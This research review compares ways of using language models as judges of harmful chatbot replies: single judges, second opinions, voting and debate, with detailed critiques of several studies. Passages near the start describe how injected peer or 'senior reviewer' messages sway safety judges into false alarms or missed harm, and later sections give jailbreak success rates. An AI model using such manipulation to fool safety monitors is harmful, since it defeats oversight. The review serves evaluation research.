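When the peers labelled safe items unsafe, the panel flagged every one of those items, including the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?", which all six models had labelled safe on their own. The false alarm rate also rose considerably when the peers abstained, so part of the increase came from asking the models again with extra text in the prompt.

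Voting made the problem worse because most of the models changed their answers in the same direction. On three of the datasets, Hu and Qu looked at cases where a model had answered "safe" when its peers abstained and then received the new "unsafe" message. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and the smaller Qwen model switched at least 99% of the time. OLMo had no such cases because it had already flagged everything when its peers abstained. The larger Qwen model switched only 10.5% of the time, but it couldn't outvote the other five models.

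Messages calling an item safe had much less effect. Across the same three datasets, when a message disagreed with the models, they switched to "unsafe" in 75.3% of cases but to "safe" in only 16.8%. Consistent with this, the panel's miss rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7% when the peers called harmful items safe.

The difference between how often a model switched to "unsafe" and how often it switched to "safe" varied a lot between models. The smaller Qwen model followed the message in both directions more than 95% of the time, while Mistral switched to "unsafe" in 99.4% of cases and to "safe" in 1.6%. The source of the message also mattered. When a single "senior reviewer" called a harmful item safe, the smaller Qwen model changed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama changed 75.8%, while Mistral and OLMo changed none. A panel with different members could therefore miss many harmful items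 after a misleading message.

Newer models weren't always better at resisting the wrong message. In a smaller test with up to 40 safe items from each of three datasets, the message changed 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's correct verdicts and 12% to 58% of the later GPT-5.4-mini's. Hu and Qu also told the smaller Qwen model to think independently, which restored 44% of the verdicts the message had changed.

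As with anchoring, developers can avoid this failure by keeping other verdicts and opinions out of the prompt. That isn't possible when agents argue before the verdict, because the judge has to read their arguments.

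## Debate between a proponent, an opponent and a judge

A debate puts arguments in front of the judge on purpose, in the hope that the proponent and the opponent will each expose the weak points in the other's case. In Luo's version, the proponent, the opponent and the judge have separate prompts with the same definitions of harm. The debate has five steps:

1. A random draw decides which debater goes first. That agent reads the conversation and writes an argument, and the other agent reads both before writing its own.
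2. A program calls the judge five times. If at least four of the five scores fall within a narrow range, the debate stops and the median becomes the final score.
3. If they don't, the debaters hold another round in a newly drawn order, with everything argued so far in view. The judge gives five more scores, and the debate can stop as before.
4. If the scores still disagree, the program calls the judge another five times and takes the median.
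5. The threshold turns the final score into a label.

In a debate about the birthday reply, the opponent might go first and argue that the reply tells the user exactly what to do, as a blunt friend might. The proponent might answer that the remark about most adults managing to use a calendar is condescending, which is enough for a 1. If the judge's scores are then 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, only three match, so the debate continues.

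This time the proponent goes first and points out that the user had already admitted the mistake and was asking for help. The opponent replies that one sharp sentence is not a personal attack. The judge gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so still only three scores match. The five final scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their median is 1, which is probably the score a single judge would give.

The median of five scores reaches the threshold exactly when at least three of the scores do. The last step is therefore a majority vote over five sampled calls to a judge that has read the debate, and this vote can magnify the effect of the arguments. If they raise the chance that one call flags a reply from 40% to 60%, the chance that the vote flags it rises from 32% to 68%.

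Luo doesn't give the judge's temperature. At zero the five scores would nearly always match, and almost every debate would end after one round.

Luo's equations also contain a different stopping rule, which ends the debate when the standard deviation of the five scores falls below a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and "a narrow range" means identical scores. If the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2, four match but the standard deviation is 0.8, so only the matching rule stops the debate. If they are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.49 but only three match, so only the standard-deviation rule stops it.

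The random speaking order is meant to offset any advantage from going first. It does so across a large test set, but each reply is still debated in only one order. If the judge favours the last argument it reads, the label on a borderline reply can depend on which side spoke last. The first speaker also cannot answer the other side if the debate stops after one round.

### What the judge reads

In Luo's equations, the judge receives the conversation and the full debate record. But according to the appendix, the judge decides "using only the original conversation" and ignores rhetorical quality. The judge may read the arguments but be told not to reward good rhetoric. Or it may never see the arguments, in which case the debate has no effect and the method is just repeated scoring.

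The equations are probably closer to what Luo ran, because the debate flagged many more replies than repeated voting did. If so, the instruction to ignore rhetoric may not have worked well. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on reported verdicts, a warning reduced the influence of a misleading note but did not remove it.

In other debates, the judge openly uses the arguments. In *iMAD* (2025), the judge evaluates how accurate each side's answer is and how well that side justifies it. The judge's prompt also includes its own outputs from earlier rounds, so its first assessment could bias later ones. The debater on the negative side may agree with its opponent when it has no good objection.

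*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes a debate about whether a model's response contains an error. Each debater defends an assigned answer but is also told to adopt valid points from the other side. The debaters' prompt favours verified quotations and decisive tests, and penalises repetition. The judge sees each debater's public argument but not its private reasoning. A similar prompt might suit harm labelling, because a proponent that had to quote the harmful sentence would find it harder to invent a vague danger.

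### Debates with and without a separate judge

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates debates by purpose. In debate for oversight, competing arguments help a judge assess an answer that it might not be able to check alone. In debate for producing answers, several models answer a question, read one another's responses and revise their own. Luo's debate is for oversight, because the debaters have fixed sides and never have to agree, and only the judge's scores count.

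The case for oversight debates is strongest when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate beat direct questioning when the debaters could read a source article that the judge could not. On tasks without that gap in information, the results were mixed. A judge of harmful responses usually sees the same conversation as the debaters, so the debaters can only point out something it overlooked or misread. This is more likely to help when a long reply hides dangerous instructions in a story than when the reply is short and simple.

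*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early system for grading text through discussion. Copies of one model, each with a different persona, discussed the quality of chatbot answers. They could speak in turn or all at once, and in one version an extra model summarised each round. They didn't have to reach a consensus. The system took the majority vote when they compared two answers and the average when they gave scores.

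On 80 open-ended questions, two agents that discussed for two turns matched the human preference more often than a single agent. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT (five more questions) and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4 (two more). When all the agents had the same persona, discussion brought no real improvement over a single agent. This suggests that varied personas are essential, but 80 questions are too few to establish much.

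The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that *ChatEval*'s scores correlate 10% to 16% better with human ratings than those from single-agent prompting. Those percentages match Chan and colleagues' comparison with another team's scoring method. On dialogue replies, *ChatEval*'s average rank correlation was 0.684, compared with 0.658 for their own single GPT-4 agent, an improvement of about 4%. The survey also describes a later design modelled on a courtroom, with a grader as judge, a critic as prosecutor and a defender.

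Debates for producing answers often aim for consensus, but agents can agree on a wrong answer. They may also argue without changing their answers. Qian had groups of recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, discuss 50 political and social questions. The agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet they ended with the option they had first chosen in 92% to 97% of cases. If they behaved the same way when labeling borderline responses for harm, the vote after a debate would usually match the vote before it.

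### A proof that debate beats voting

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, debate improves on a majority vote. In their model, several judges first answer alone. They then read one another's responses and answer again, until they all agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they reach the maximum without agreeing, the majority decides.

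Behind each response is an interpretation of the task, which Hu and colleagues call a latent concept. For the birthday reply, one interpretation might be "a put-down" and another "brisk advice from a friend". After reading n responses, an agent updates its belief in each interpretation by Bayes' rule:

P(interpretation | task, responses) ∝ P(interpretation) × P(task | interpretation) × P(response 1 | interpretation) × … × P(response n | interpretation)

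A response that is more likely under the correct interpretation than under any other raises belief in the correct one. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The correct interpretation gives a higher chance of the right answer than any other interpretation does.
- The task itself is more likely under the correct interpretation than under any other.
- No agent rules out any interpretation completely at the start.
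- Once the interpretation is fixed, a response depends only on that interpretation and the model, and the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one agent's initial response fits the correct interpretation best.

Hu and colleagues derive two results from these assumptions. If at least one response in a round fits the correct interpretation best, the next round's answers are better than if none does. The debate's final answer is also more likely to be right than the initial majority vote.

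This claim is about average accuracy, and debate can still make individual labels wrong. Suppose four of seven judges start with the right label and three with the wrong one. Each right response is three times as likely under the correct interpretation as under the wrong one, but each wrong response is more distinctive and is ten times as likely under the wrong interpretation as under the correct one. If the judges had no initial preference between the interpretations, the responses together would favour the wrong one by 10³ to 3⁴, or about 12 to 1. The debate would probably overturn an initial vote that was right.

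Hu and colleagues tested the method with seven copies of one model at a time, on six sets of questions and comparisons, none of which involved labelling harm. Debate was more accurate than voting in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and test, less accurate in six, and tied in one. The largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar. The largest loss was from 81.8% to 74.0%, for Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench. Most of the differences were within the standard errors, and the losses suggest that the assumptions don't always hold.

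On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the copies mostly agreed by the second round, so usually either all seven were right or all seven were wrong. Debate therefore removes most of the disagreement that would be a useful warning sign, and a developer who sends disputed replies to people would need to save the labels from before the debate.

Hu and colleagues also stop the debate early, when the distribution of the number of correct judges has barely changed for two rounds in a row. Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The rule requires knowing which judges are correct, so developers can use it on labelled data to choose a number of rounds but can't apply it directly to new replies. Luo's rule uses only the judge's scores, so developers can apply it to each new reply.

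### A proof that voting does most of the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a different model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. Let a be the weight on the correct answer, S the total weight, N the number of agents and c the number that gave the correct answer. The agent's chance of being right changes from p = a/S to

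p′ = (a + c) / (S + N).

If all the agents have the same chance p, the expected value of c is Np. The expected value of p′ is then (pS + pN)/(S + N), which equals p. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale. Debate can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average p stays the same.

For example, if five agents each have a weight of 3 on the right label and 2 on the wrong one, p is 60%. If all five give the right label in the first round, p rises to 80%. If only one does, p falls to 40%. The expected number of right answers is three, which leaves p at 60%.

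In this model, a majority vote would be right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% of the time after one round. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the agents have all read the same answers, so their mistakes are less independent and voting corrects fewer of them.

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate on seven tests, using five copies of the same model. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% across the tests and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 72.4% and 69.9%. The agents' mean individual accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts.

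Mathematics accounts for much of voting's lead. With Qwen, voting got 99% on the arithmetic test, while no form of debate exceeded 84%. Results on the five tests that weren't about arithmetic or word problems don't clearly favour either method. Qwen averaged 69.1% with voting and 70.3% with two rounds of ordinary debate, while Llama averaged 66.1% with voting and 64.7% with debate.

The test closest to harm labelling was HH-RLHF, in which the models chose the more helpful or harmless of two responses. Qwen scored 48.7% with voting and 46.7% to 50.7% with debate, while Llama scored 49.7% with voting and 44.3% to 54.0% with debate. Guessing would score 50%, so the models could barely do the task, and the results are almost no evidence about whether debate helps a competent judge of harm.

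Debate did improve when the team made each agent keep a correct answer once it had given one. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. This method requires knowing the right answer, so it shows only how much debate could improve. A practical version protected answers that matched the majority, or sometimes had agents switch to the majority's answer. It averaged 74% to 76%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below voting.

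### Which assumptions fit harm labels

The proofs reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from one another. Hu and colleagues model each response as evidence about how to interpret the task, with some responses being stronger evidence than others. Choi and colleagues model agents as counting answers, without giving extra weight to better arguments.

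| Assumption | Made by | Fit with harm labelling |
|---|---|---|
| One interpretation is correct and makes the right label most likely | Hu and colleagues | Good for explicit instructions for a crime, poor for borderline replies on which competent people differ |
| At least one agent starts with the correct interpretation | Hu and colleagues | Fails when all the judges share a mistake |
| Responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed | Hu and colleagues | Doubtful, because copies of a model share biases and debaters read one another |
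| Agents count answers, not reasons | Choi and colleagues | Plausible for disputes about tone, poor when one agent finds a passage the others missed |
| Agents start with equal beliefs and all see the same answers | Choi and colleagues | Good for copies of one judge, poor for a panel of different models |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous tasks weaken their assumption of a single correct interpretation, and that shared biases or copying can violate independence. The starting condition can also fail, since Kohli's nine models sometimes all agreed on a wrong label. In those cases, a debate among them would have started with no correct answer.

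The model of Choi and colleagues probably fits borderline replies better, because the agents have all read the same two sentences and another opinion about the tone adds little evidence. The model of Hu and colleagues is more convincing for replies with a specific hidden danger, because an agent can settle the question by pointing to the passage.

Neither theorem applies directly to Luo's debate, because both describe equals who revise their own answers, whereas Luo's debaters defend assigned sides and a separate judge decides. The proponent would call any reply harmful, so its claim isn't evidence of harm, and the judge can learn only from the content of its argument.

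### How assigned roles can tilt the verdict

A debate can favor one side even when both get the same number of turns. With Luo's rubric for insults and the threshold at 1, the proponent only has to show that a reply might offend, while the opponent has to show that it contains nothing offensive. Raising the threshold to 2 gives the proponent the harder job.

A debate also makes every reply look disputed, because the proponent will find something to say against even a harmless recipe. The judge then has to weigh a danger that it might never have considered alone. The judge may also respond more strongly to one side. In Hu and Qu's experiment with invented peers, models switched to "unsafe" far more readily than to "safe". Both effects would lead to more flags on borderline replies, as Luo reports for debate.

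*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of roles directly, though on writing quality rather than harm. Six models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. In the debate, a strict judge was told to assume that the text had flaws, and a lenient judge was told to give credit for strengths or the benefit of the doubt. Both scored each text, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four more rounds. The final score was the average of the two.

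The table gives the root-mean-square error (roughly the typical distance from the human score, in points) and the rank correlation with the human scores. All figures are averages over the six models.

| Arrangement | Essays, error | Essays, correlation | Summaries, error | Summaries, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
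| One lenient judge | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |

The debate between strict and lenient judges raised the error on essays from 0.644 to 0.935. Making both judges neutral removed about 70% of that increase on essays and nearly all of it on summaries. But it restored only about a third of the lost rank correlation on essays, so the discussion itself also seems to have lowered the correlation.

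The strict judge had more influence than the lenient one. On essays, the strict judge working alone scored 0.75 points below the human average, and the lenient judge scored 0.09 above it. If the debate had settled midway between them, its scores would have been about 0.33 too low. They were 0.59 too low, so the lenient judge must have changed its scores more than the strict judge did. Hiding each judge's scores from the other raised the error further, to 1.040, which suggests that anchoring on the other judge's scores was not the main cause.

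The result depends partly on the models and the human scores. In the debate, GPT-4o-mini's error on essays rose from 0.518 to 1.207, while Gemma 3 27B's hardly changed. The neutral judge already scored more harshly than the human raters, so adding a strict colleague increased the error and making the judge lenient reduced it. If the judges had been too generous, a strict role might have reduced the error. The "neutral" prompt for summaries also described the judge as a "strict and consistent evaluator", which may have raised the neutral judge's error and made the debate look less harmful by comparison.

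These findings might not carry over to Luo's debate, because its debaters give no scores. Song and colleagues averaged the scores of judges told to be strict or lenient, so any bias from those instructions directly affected the result. Luo's judge has no side and could learn to expect exaggeration from both debaters. But the lenient judge in Song and colleagues' study moved towards the strict one after reading its reasons, and a separate judge might be just as easy to persuade.

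In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an arrangement closer to Luo's in this respect. A judge compared two answers, a critic instructed to encourage disagreement challenged its verdict, and the judge then made the final decision. The team checked how often the verdict stayed the same after changes that shouldn't matter. When they swapped the order of the answers, one judge kept 77% of its verdicts before any criticism, but only 59% to 75% after one exchange, depending on the critic. When they padded one of the answers, the figure fell from 74% to between 61% and 66%. Further rounds made little difference.

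Some of that drop may be random, because a longer exchange gives the verdict more chances to change. A judge that labels one reply at a time also cannot be biased by the order of answers. Still, the critic influenced the judge even though the judge made the final decision.

Luo could test whether the roles cause the extra flags by replacing the two debaters with two neutral analysts and keeping the same judge, rounds and stopping rule. The roles would be the cause if the extra flags disappeared, but if they remained, the longer prompt would be a likely cause, since false alarms in Hu and Qu's panel rose even when the added text contained no opinion.

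## All four arrangements on the same responses

Most of the studies so far tested one or two arrangements, often on tasks other than harm labelling. *DialogGuard*, which Luo posted in December 2025, runs all four on the same chatbot replies and compares their labels with human labels.

The replies come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and Llama models wrote most of them. Luo chose five of the dataset's 19 categories of harm, all concerning how a chatbot treats people: privacy violations, discrimination, manipulation, psychological harm and insults. Each of the five has its own test set, half harmful and half safe. DeepSeek, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus models were each used in turn as the judge.

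Luo also tested two simple baselines that read the reply but not the user's prompt. One is a keyword list, which flags a reply if it contains a phrase such as "identity theft" or "you don't have a choice". The other is BART-large-MNLI, an entailment model that is far smaller than the judges and estimates whether one text implies another. For example, it flags a reply as manipulative if it gives the label "manipulative" a probability of at least 50%.

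The table averages results over privacy violations, manipulation, insults and psychological harm, and over the three models. Luo doesn't report false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from the other figures. AUROC again measures how well the scores separate harmful replies from safe ones, with ties counting as half.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
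| Single judge | 76.5% | 91.6% | 38.7% | 0.81 |
| Second-opinion agent | 80.6% | 94.2% | 32.9% | 0.85 |
| Vote of ten | 77.2% | 92.7% | 38.3% | 0.81 |
| Debate | 65.8% | 98.7% | 67.1% | 0.82 |
| Keyword list | 62.4% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.63 |
| Entailment model | 68.6% | 90.5% | 54.0% | 0.84 |

The order of the four arrangements was the same for each of these harms. These are the accuracies, averaged over the three models:

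| Harm | Single judge | Second-opinion agent | Vote of ten | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 81.0% | 85.5% | 82.2% | 73.2% |
| Manipulation | 73.5% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 60.5% |
| Insults | 77.3% | 84.0% | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Psychological harm | 74.0% | 76.0% | 74.7% | 59.8% |

On discrimination, the single judge averaged 80.0% and a vote of 20 averaged 80.8%. Debate again did worse than the single judge. With GPT-4o-mini, debate scored 66.5% and the single judge scored 79.5%.

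The second-opinion agent beat the single judge in all 12 combinations of model and harm in the tables, by 1 to 10.5 percentage points. On insults with Qwen-Plus, the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 51% to 28% while recall hardly changed. On privacy violations with the same model, it came from higher recall, which rose from 72% to 94%, although false alarms also rose from 8% to 19%.

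The choice of model often mattered more than the choice of arrangement. As single judges of discrimination, DeepSeek was right 89.0% of the time and Qwen-Plus 71.5%. That gap is about four times the average gain from a second opinion.

### Why debate scored so low

Debate missed almost no harmful replies, but it flagged about two thirds of the safe ones. The worst case was psychological harm with Qwen-Plus, where recall was 99% and accuracy 53%. Out of 100 harmful and 100 safe replies, that means 106 correct labels, 99 on harmful replies and 7 on safe ones, so debate flagged the other 93 safe replies.

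Debate flagged 93% of the safe replies, while the single judge flagged 55%. Luo says that debate tends to over-flag ambiguous cases, but 93% of the safe replies can't all have been ambiguous unless the test set was very unusual.

Debate's poor accuracy may instead be due to a badly placed threshold, the usual cause when ordering is good but accuracy is poor, as in the rank-correlation example at the start. Debate was about as good as the single judge at giving harmful replies higher scores than safe ones, with an average AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.81. Both had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human labels.

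We can check this by working backwards from Luo's metrics. The judge scores each reply 0, 1 or 2, so the median of five scores is also 0, 1 or 2. For psychological harm with Qwen-Plus, the accuracy, recall, AUROC and correlations fit these counts, out of 100 safe and 100 harmful replies.

| Score | Safe, single judge | Safe, debate | Harmful, single judge | Harmful, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
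| 0 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 17 | 63 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 30 | 98 | 95 |

Debate gave a 2 to fewer safe replies than the single judge did, but it gave a 1 to most of the replies that the single judge would have scored 0. In Luo's rubric, a 1 for psychological harm means "possible" harm, including language that might cause discomfort or self-doubt, which is easy for the proponent to argue.

These counts match the published accuracy only if a score of 1 was enough to flag a reply. With the threshold at 2, debate's accuracy in this case would have been 82.5% instead of 53%, and the single judge's would have been 80% instead of 72.5%.

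At a threshold of 2, the same calculation for all 12 combinations gives an average accuracy of about 79% for debate and 78% for the single judge. Debate would have caught about 84% of the harmful replies and flagged 26% of the safe ones. These averages are approximate because a few of the published figures are slightly inconsistent, and Luo did not test a threshold of 2. Still, the results make it unlikely that reading the arguments made the judge much worse at telling harmful replies from safe ones. The arguments mostly raised the judge's scores, while the threshold did not change.

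That is more favorable to debate than Luo's accuracy figures are, but it gives little reason to use debate, because even at the higher threshold debate would only have matched a single judge that makes one call.

Raising the threshold would have increased the single judge's accuracy on psychological harm from 74% to about 82% and on manipulation from about 74% to 80%, but lowered it on insults from 77% to 75%, and probably on privacy violations too. The human annotators gave yes/no labels under the dataset's own definitions, and their "yes" may not begin at the same point on Luo's scale for each harm. A developer should therefore set the threshold separately for each harm in each arrangement.

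*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 judge the same replies and tried several ways to combine their judgments, including a majority vote, a rule that flags a reply if any judge does, and a weighted average of scores from 1 to 5. For the weighted average, the team chose the weights and threshold that agreed best with human labels on a calibration set. Scores from 1 to 5 worked better than yes/no verdicts, probably because a team can adjust the threshold on a score afterwards. Results on the calibration set will be slightly too good because the team chose the weights and threshold to fit it.

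### How Luo's claims hold up

According to the abstract, multi-agent methods detect risks more accurately than single judges and the baselines. This is true of the second-opinion agent but not of debate, which was less accurate than the single judge in all 12 combinations and had a lower average than the entailment model.

The results section calls the benefit of voting marginal, and the numbers support this, although the abstract also names voting, along with the second opinion, as offering the best trade-off between accuracy, agreement with human ratings and robustness. Ten votes beat the single judge in six of the 12 combinations, tied in three and lost in three. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points, or between one and two replies out of 200. Using more than ten votes didn't help. Over privacy violations, insults and psychological harm, accuracy was 78.2% with ten votes and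 78.1% with 40.

Luo adds in the conclusion that single judges are sensitive to random sampling and that combining agents gives more consistent results. But the robustness tests don't compare the two, because Luo varied the temperature only for the single judge.

On insults, the entailment model was right 80.5% of the time, more often than any of the three single judges, which scored 74.0%, 78.0% and 80.0%. Luo nevertheless says that *DialogGuard* consistently outperforms the entailment model.

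That row may contain a mistake. The keyword list's results for insults fit a test set with 113 harmful replies out of 200, and its results for psychological harm fit one with 99. The entailment model's results fit the opposite assignment, so one baseline's two rows were probably swapped. If the entailment model's rows were swapped, its 80.5% belongs to psychological harm, where it would beat every single judge and every second-opinion pair, the best of which scored 79.5%. Either way, a small model that never saw the user's prompt did better than all three single judges on one of the five harms.

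The entailment model's threshold also fit poorly on manipulation, where its accuracy was 59.5% but its AUROC was 0.92, higher than that of any of the judges. It gave most of the safe replies a probability above 50%, though usually a lower one than it gave the harmful replies. With a better threshold, it could have been competitive with the judges. The AUROC comparison does favour it somewhat, because probabilities produce fewer ties than a three-level scale. The second-opinion pair has a smaller advantage of the same kind, because its weighted scores can take nine values.

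Luo's study with practitioners adds some support. Each of the 12 practitioners held eight conversations with a chatbot, four of them with clearly raised psychosocial risk, and then read the system's scores and explanations. They reported that the evaluations mostly matched what they would have flagged and sometimes pointed out borderline material they might have missed. But they saw the system's scores before giving their opinions, which may have swayed them, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with each arrangement.

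### How much evidence this is

The size of the test sets is uncertain. Luo describes 200 harmful and 200 safe replies for each harm, but the judges' results look like those from sets half that size. All 48 recalls behind the first table are whole percentages. With 200 harmful replies, each one caught would add half a percent to a judge's recall, so about half of the recalls should have ended in .5. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percent, which also fits 200 replies in total. The baselines' results fit sets of 200 as well, but with unequal numbers of harmful and safe replies, so the baselines and the judges evidently labelled different samples.

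At an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 400 replies and 5.5 with 200. Luo says that the samples give narrow confidence intervals but doesn't report any. On a given harm, most of the differences between the single judge, the second-opinion agent and voting are smaller than the margin for 200 replies.

Counting how many labels changed in each direction is a better test than the margin for one accuracy, because the arrangements labelled the same replies. A lead of 4 points on 200 replies is 8 replies. If a second opinion corrected 8 labels and changed no others, luck would be a poor explanation, because a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if corrections and mistakes were equally likely. If it corrected 24 labels and made 16 wrong, the lead would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time.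 Luo doesn't report these counts.

The second opinion won all 12 comparisons. The comparisons were not independent, because the three models labelled the same replies, but a method with no effect would probably have lost at least one. It is still unclear whether the review or the written reasons caused the improvement.

It is also unclear which DeepSeek model Luo used, because the text names DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the caption of the results table names DeepSeek-R1. R1 always writes out long reasoning before it answers. If Luo used R1, the single judge reasoned before scoring even though its prompt asked for no explanation, so the comparison with the second-opinion pair means something different for that model than for the other two.

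Half of the data is harmful, unlike in ordinary traffic. Every item is in English and consists of one prompt and one reply. Manipulation and psychological harm often build up over several turns, so a judge might miss more of them in practice than it did here.

The judges are also old, with GPT-4o-mini dating from July 2024. On a small set of borderline harmless replies in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), it wrongly flagged 58.1% as harmful, while GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8%. False alarms were the main weakness of every arrangement in Luo's study, so a newer single judge might remove more of them than a second opinion did. But newer models can still miss harmful replies. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, human annotators found ten that a commercial safety judge had passed with high confidence, and no language model judge, including frontier models, caught more than one.

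### Partial comparisons with other judges

Luo's study appears to be the only published test of all four arrangements on the same harm labels. Several later studies cover two or three of the arrangements.

The closest study to a comparison of all four arrangements is *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested single judges, panels and debate. The judges were 16 small open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They saw a reference answer and judged whether a model's answer to a question in mathematics, science or general reasoning was correct. Each setup produced 64,824 verdicts. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time.

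Laddha and colleagues formed every panel of three from the five best judges. Voting raised accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, half the standard error. In their debates, three agents gave independent verdicts and then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds, stopping if they all agreed and otherwise taking a majority vote. The agents were either different models or copies of one model at three temperatures. Every debate setup was less accurate than the best single judge, by 0.69 to 3.29 points.

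With so many verdicts, losses of that size are well beyond sampling error. A misplaced threshold, which probably explains Luo's result, can't explain them, because the agents answered only "correct" or "incorrect". So debate can lower accuracy for other reasons. But checking an answer against a reference leaves little to argue about, and these agents had no assigned sides. The study is better evidence on whether discussion helps judges that are already about 90% accurate than on whether a proponent and an opponent help with a subtle insult.

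In their work on psychosis, Reese and colleagues also compared single judges with a panel. The majority vote of three models reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini alone, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. As in the panel studies described earlier, voting beat the average judge but not the best one. Across the seven yes/no questions, the panel's agreement ranged from 0.34 on embellishment to 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help.

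*SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, suggests the opposite. It compared several judges with human labels on replies to jailbreak prompts, and a multi-agent judge did best, with an F1 score of 0.99. The classifier Llama Guard scored 0.90, though both judges had a kappa of 0.80. The multi-agent judge's estimate of how often attacks succeeded was also within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure. This judge works in several rounds and separately assesses things such as the instruction, the answer and the goal, so it is closer to a structured checklist than to Luo's debate. Its advantage may also come from using a large general model, since Llama Guard is a small classifier.

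None of these studies settles whether Luo's ranking would hold with current models. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) shows how to handle the statistics, which Luo doesn't do. It tests a debate among copies of one model on six benchmarks, compares verdicts item by item, and allows for the fact that verdicts on related items tend to be right or wrong together. It also reports how debate changes recall for each class of label, which would have exposed Luo's false alarms immediately. Unlike Luo, though, it has no single judge running the same model, so it can't show whether debate itself caused the differences, as the paper acknowledges.

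A better test would combine the two by choosing each arrangement's threshold on one half of the labelled replies and measuring accuracy on the other half. That way, an arrangement wouldn't look less accurate just because its scores were higher or lower overall. The test would also need more replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points in accuracy, the second half would need about 500 replies if the two arrangements disagreed on a tenth of the labels, and about 1,000 if they disagreed on a fifth.

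## Where debate improved agreement with human labels

Debate did much better in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, which Lin, Shen and colleagues revised in March 2026. For Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, agreement with human labels rose from a kappa of 0.571 without a debate to 0.733 after one. A single call to GPT-4o reached 0.759.

The team tested its judge on HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 chatbot replies that it built and labelled for the purpose. It took 100 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and sent them to 11 chatbots, either unchanged or altered by one of 11 jailbreak methods. The unchanged requests drew a harmful reply 5% of the time. Methods that add strings of characters to the request succeeded about 7% of the time. Methods that reword the request succeeded 19% to 48% of the time, and those that build up to it over several turns, 35% to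 59%. If each method supplied about the same number of replies, roughly 29% of the set is harmful.

### How the critic and the defender work

Each reply goes through five steps:

1. A program gives the lowest score to any reply shorter than 20 characters and marks short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot" as safe. A language model then looks for refusals among the rest.
2. A model picks the five safety aspects that matter most for this request and reply.
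3. The program deletes text that the reply copied from the request, and a model can find and remove other clutter, such as meaningless strings.
4. A critic argues that the reply breaks the rubric on some of the five aspects and proposes a risk level. A defender offers other readings or missing context and proposes its own level. They continue for up to three rounds, but stop early if they settle on the same level or start repeating themselves.
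5. A judge reads the exchange and gives a score from 1 to 10, which the program converts to a yes/no label.

Suppose a jailbreak asks a chatbot to play a retired burglar telling stories, and one story describes breaking into a locked house. The critic might point out that the burglar names a tool, and the defender might answer that the story never explains how to use it. If one of the five aspects is practical help with crime, both agents have to address whether a reader could copy the break-in, and the judge might give the reply a 4. Without that aspect, they could spend all three rounds on a less relevant question, such as whether a burglar should be the hero of a story.

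The second step is there because small models tend to lose track of the topic in a long exchange. The third step keeps the agents from using their turns to discuss the text that disguises a jailbreak's request.

### What each round added

The team also ran the judge with different numbers of rounds and with some steps removed. All these results are for Qwen3-14B.

| Version | Kappa |
|---|---|
| No debate, no refusal screen, no aspects, no cleaning | 0.520 |
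| No debate | 0.571 |
| One round | 0.696 |
| Two rounds | 0.714 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 |
| Four rounds | 0.726 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 |
| Three rounds without the five aspects | 0.724 |

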